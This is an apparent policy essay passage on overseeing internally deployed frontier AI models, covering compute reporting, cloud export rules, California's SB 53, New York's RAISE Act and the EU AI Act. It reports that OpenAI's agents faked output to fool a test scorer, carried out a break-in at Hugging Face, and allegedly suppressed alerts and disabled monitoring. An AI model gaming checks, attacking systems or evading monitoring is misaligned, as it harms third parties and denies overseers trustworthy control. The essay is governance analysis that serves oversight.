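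President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the cloud rule as a proposal. The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have made providers report OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues had recommended extending it to American customers.

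A different rule followed in November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. American rules had barred exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2023. But according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), those companies still appeared free to rent the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

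The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows a data centre will provide too much computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips.

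That is less than a hundredth of the cluster in the training calculation. The rule also limits total capacity across linked data centres rather than the size of a run, so it covers inference as well as training, and a customer can't avoid the limit by dividing a run among linked sites. A rule for American developers could usefully copy these features.

The new rule relies on data centres knowing their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they serve companies from the restricted countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A data centre that already exceeds the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

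The government may have to defend the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Even if the rule survives, it gives the public no information about an American company that trains a model in the United States.

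### Whether providers would make good inspectors

Providers have a financial interest in the developers they would be checking. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A provider that reported a violation could lose one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own investment.

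Banks have a similar conflict when they report rich clients, so governments require the reports and fine banks that don't file them. A law on compute could require providers to send basic records to a regulator automatically, so nobody at Microsoft would have to decide whether to report OpenAI. The regulator could compare records from several providers and inspect some of the data centres itself.

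This check is much weaker for developers that own their clusters. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company provides compute to itself, since Google could otherwise avoid them by calling its AI work internal. But Google's cloud staff would then be reporting on Google's AI researchers, who work under the same chief executive. A regulator would need its own evidence. A power meter outside the company's control could help most here, where chips get the least outside scrutiny, but nobody has tried this method in a real data centre.

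Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. The size and timing of a training run can reveal a company's plans, and detailed measurements from its chips could reveal parts of a model's design. Anthropic might be especially reluctant to let Google or SpaceX see these measurements, because both also develop AI. However, a provider already has most of the basic records. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the scheme to the few customers with frontier-scale compute, and keeping the detailed records confidential unless there is an investigation.

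Giving providers the power to cut off a developer would let them stop a training run quickly, but a president who controlled that power could also shut down every developer except a favoured one. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any use of a checking system to enforce rules. A government could also require record-keeping without ordering anyone to switch off chips.

The records would be most valuable to evaluators who already work inside a developer. They could ask for a list of all the developer's large jobs, add up the operations, and compare the result with its cloud providers' totals. A large gap could indicate poor utilisation or an undisclosed model, and the evaluators could then ask which. METR, for example, could use the providers' totals to find out how much of OpenAI's computing lies outside the RL run it is examining.

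## Laws on models used only inside the company

Evaluators can compare a developer's list of jobs with its cloud providers' totals only if the developer agrees to show them the list. A law could require the developer to show it. Most AI rules, however, follow product safety law, in which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that affect in some way models a company only uses itself. California's and New York's laws deal with internal use most directly, but even they don't require a company to tell the public that a particular internal model exists.

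### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places extra duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Developers must publish a report on a new model before deploying it, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. But "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, so a company that never does this never has to publish a report. When a company does release a model, it must give the release date but not the date its staff first used the model. Outsiders would need that earlier date to work out the company's real lead.

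Large developers have two duties that cover internal use. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", protect unreleased weights, and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

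Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers development, storage and use as well as release, so it applies to a model that never leaves the company.

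But it leaves out much of what would matter in a software feedback loop. A company whose AI had made research ten times faster would not have to report the speed-up itself. A company would also not have to report that its chief executive had reserved the best model for himself, unless it thought this could lead to the kind of catastrophe the law describes.

The revenue test creates another gap, because a developer that keeps its models inside the company may earn too little to face all of the law's disclosure duties. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before superintelligence, could train a model above the threshold and still earn far less than $500 million, since money from investors isn't revenue. Unless an affiliate's revenue brought it over the limit, it wouldn't have to produce a framework or regular summaries. It would still have to report the most serious incidents,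 and it couldn't legally mislead people about catastrophic risk.

### Who reads the summaries

Cal OES, the state's emergency office, lets developers file their summaries through a secure online portal, according to its page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. Transformer reported in July that a single AI science adviser was responsible for reviewing them.

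The law doesn't specify what a summary should contain. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer that companies' safety practices don't have to meet any minimum standard, and that outsiders cannot know what the companies file.

If a summary of internal use is alarming, the adviser has few options. SB 53 doesn't authorize the emergency office or the governor to make a company stop using a model. It lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

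The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including for false and misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law counts as large. A developer has to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can also enforce the promises it makes there. This gives the framework some force, but also gives companies a reason to promise little.

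Transformer thought the most the adviser could do was send the Attorney General a strongly worded email. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and asked for an injunction, so such an email might achieve more than it seems. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had published a detailed account of it. If a company's summary understated the risks of a secret model, the state would have much less evidence to act on.

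An earlier, stricter version of the bill required annual independent audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Later amendments removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Transformer attributes the loss of public disclosure to fierce opposition from companies. From 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymised annual totals of safety incidents, but these won't show which company had which model.

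### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same wording on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Duty or protection | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework that covers internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of internal risk | Every three months, as a rule | Every three months |
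| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

New York learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The state's Department of Financial Services can also issue regulations, which may be a more useful difference from California's system. Transformer notes that these regulations could in theory specify what a company must put in its reports, which would fix a basic weakness of the Californian system. However, the RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer with no business there might escape it.

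Illinois' SB 315 adds outside auditors from January 2028. According to Transformer, they will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good. An auditor could still catch a company that promised to review every internal model and then skipped one, which California's adviser would struggle to discover from a summary.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

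The European Union's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal deployment, so lawyers must infer the answer from its definitions. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act plausibly covers most internal use, though Pistillo calls the question open. He also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which called for more oversight of such use.

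The Act applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Giving an unreleased coding agent to OpenAI's staff in Ireland would seem to qualify. The Act also covers foreign companies when people use an AI system's output in the Union. A developer that runs a model in California and sends the results to its researchers in Paris might therefore fall under the Act.

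But the Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and servers, from the general-purpose model inside it. The duties designed for frontier models apply only once a company places a model "on the market". Pistillo argues that this can include internal models, citing Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A model needs access to tools and data to do much AI research, so most of the important internal models would be part of such systems and would count. Pistillo thinks the opposite reading would make little sense, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but leave out the most capable ones.

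A developer could argue that Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Pistillo replies that the Act treats product-oriented research separately, and he borrows the distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can take place at full factory scale. By this analogy, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but an agent that improved the training of the next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that size is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used for pure science. EU data protection law also takes a broader view of scientific research, including technological development and privately funded work.

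Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model into service. Pistillo thinks the exemption ends when staff start using the model, but finds it unclear which parts of training and testing it covers before then. It might therefore cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Recital 97 also contains an exception that poses a difficulty for Pistillo's view, and he quotes it in a footnote. The duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could hardly claim this exception for a model that designs its next product. A company that sold nothing would have a much better claim, so European law, like California's, may be weakest for a developer that never releases anything.

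The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A developer's report on a model must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But Kwon and Casper point out that this report is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, deploying a model internally might be enough to require the full report.

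The dispute has mattered more since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a company to withdraw it from the market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Ordering withdrawal would have little effect on a model that was never on sale, but the power to test it could be very useful.

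### How OpenAI interprets its duties

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the European Code. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework would still be the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible in Europe, where its own board oversees the risks.

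SB 53 seems to require more than the framework's promise to assess internal models "in some cases", when they might circumvent oversight. The law requires a developer to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The word "including" implies that there are other risks to assess, such as an employee designing a weapon with an unrestricted model that follows every instruction.

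OpenAI deals with part of this danger elsewhere in the document by screening staff, restricting access to unreleased models and watching for unusual activity. But it doesn't clearly promise to assess the risk for each internal model, and the phrase "in some cases" leaves it considerable freedom to decide which models qualify.

The company's other policies may go further, as its safety review before internal use does, but SB 53 requires a developer to comply only with its own framework. For other safety policies, the law mainly forbids the developer from misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company can therefore more easily abandon a practice that appears only in a blog post.

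### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Any of four events counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
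- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, wrote that the break-in "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" for reporting under the California, New York or Illinois law, according to Transformer. He thought this showed that lawmakers had set the reporting threshold far too high.

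The provision on deception could support a different answer. OpenAI's agents faked output to fool OpenAI's own scorer. The company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the company itself, so the exception for tests may not apply. The law also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one way a catastrophe could happen, and the agents had just carried one out.

OpenAI could reply that a test scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, that the fakes all came from small experiments, and that the break-in didn't show a materially higher risk of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's position seems somewhat stronger on the wording of the law. The provision fits the Californian complaint much better, because that complaint claims that internal agents later suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

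Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records. The deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after connecting the two incidents, two weeks before a report would have been due. A duty to report would have mattered more for the GitHub posting, which OpenAI disclosed much more slowly. But that incident injured nobody and apparently didn't involve deceiving the company, so SB 53 probably didn't cover it either.

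The European Code is a better fit. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release it. This requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, as long as the AI Act applies to the model.

### Employees who speak up

Officials who can't see inside a company depend heavily on insiders for information. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates on their response.

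The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as Kwon and Casper note. A programmer on another team who happened to discover a secret loyalty might not qualify. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists or outside researchers. It would not have protected the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who went to the *New York Times*. It also doesn't obviously protect the employees who spoke to Axios, or the researchers OpenAI reportedly dismissed over information they shared with outsiders, although other laws might.

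### What a fuller account would contain

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws, one of which is unclear scope. The California and New York laws, for example, do not define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when its experiments with a model have become extensive internal use.

The laws also assume that a model stays much the same between assessments, but a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and gives new tools throughout February. Each change may be too small to trigger a new report, but together they make the model far more capable. If AI were speeding up the research, a lot could change in the three months between summaries.

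Officials still can't independently find out which internal models exist. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let federal officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. But they would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying covers only models that leave the developer's custody.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls that work research. Regulators could also set a limit on total inference, which would be easier to check but might cover harmless uses. For enforcement, Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with revenue, personal liability for executives who lie about internal models, and a ban on new releases until the company's internal use complies. The ban would not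 deter a company that doesn't plan to release anything.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions for companies to answer. The questions apply to any model that does sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it.

| Heading | What a company would disclose | Risks that Charnock and colleagues concede |
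|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on research tests, and their share of internal computing | Rivals may learn of a new training run or feel pressure to speed up |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training people review | Rivals may copy the company's methods, and weak supervision may damage its reputation |
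| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, how it has tried to defeat its own monitors, and results of misalignment tests | Attackers or misaligned models may learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it would respond to alarming behaviour | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or use a rival's weaker rules to excuse its own |

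Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If companies won't answer every question, they would prioritise four: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

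Evaluators have made some progress on the question about abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report in May 2026. Pistillo notes that the report found internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. This is useful outside evidence, but it covers February and March, before most of the unreleased models that caused alarm later in the year.

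Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company had and how long each had been running, but gave this lower priority. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge whether a model is safe. But regulators would need to know when each deployment began to find out whether one company is pulling far ahead of the others.

### The case against heavier duties

Detailed reports would give a state office every developer's test results, research plans and monitoring methods, making it an attractive target for spies. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish under SB 53, but they have to trust the state to protect what they file privately. A leak could help a rival catch up or help a thief find the most valuable model.

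Heavier duties would also take staff time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could draw on tests and safety documents the company already produces. They don't estimate the total cost. Repeatedly testing a model that changes every week could be expensive. Kwon and Casper add that too broad a definition of internal use could burden ordinary experiments and discourage useful research.

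More information is also of limited use to officials who can't evaluate it. If six developers each filed a long technical report every quarter, California's single adviser would have about two weeks to review each one and no independent way to check the claims. The public might then believe the state was supervising the companies when it was only collecting their reports.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit clinical trial plans before testing a drug on people. Both systems protect commercial secrets, but they rely on many expert staff. An AI regulator would have to recruit these experts from the same small group of people the developers want to hire.

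A state could begin with a much shorter, confidential filing that lists each developer's most capable models and the dates when training ended and staff first used them. The filing would reveal little about how the models work, and one adviser could read it in an afternoon. Officials could use it to decide which models to ask about, though it wouldn't show whether a model was safe, and they could compare the dates with the cloud providers' records.
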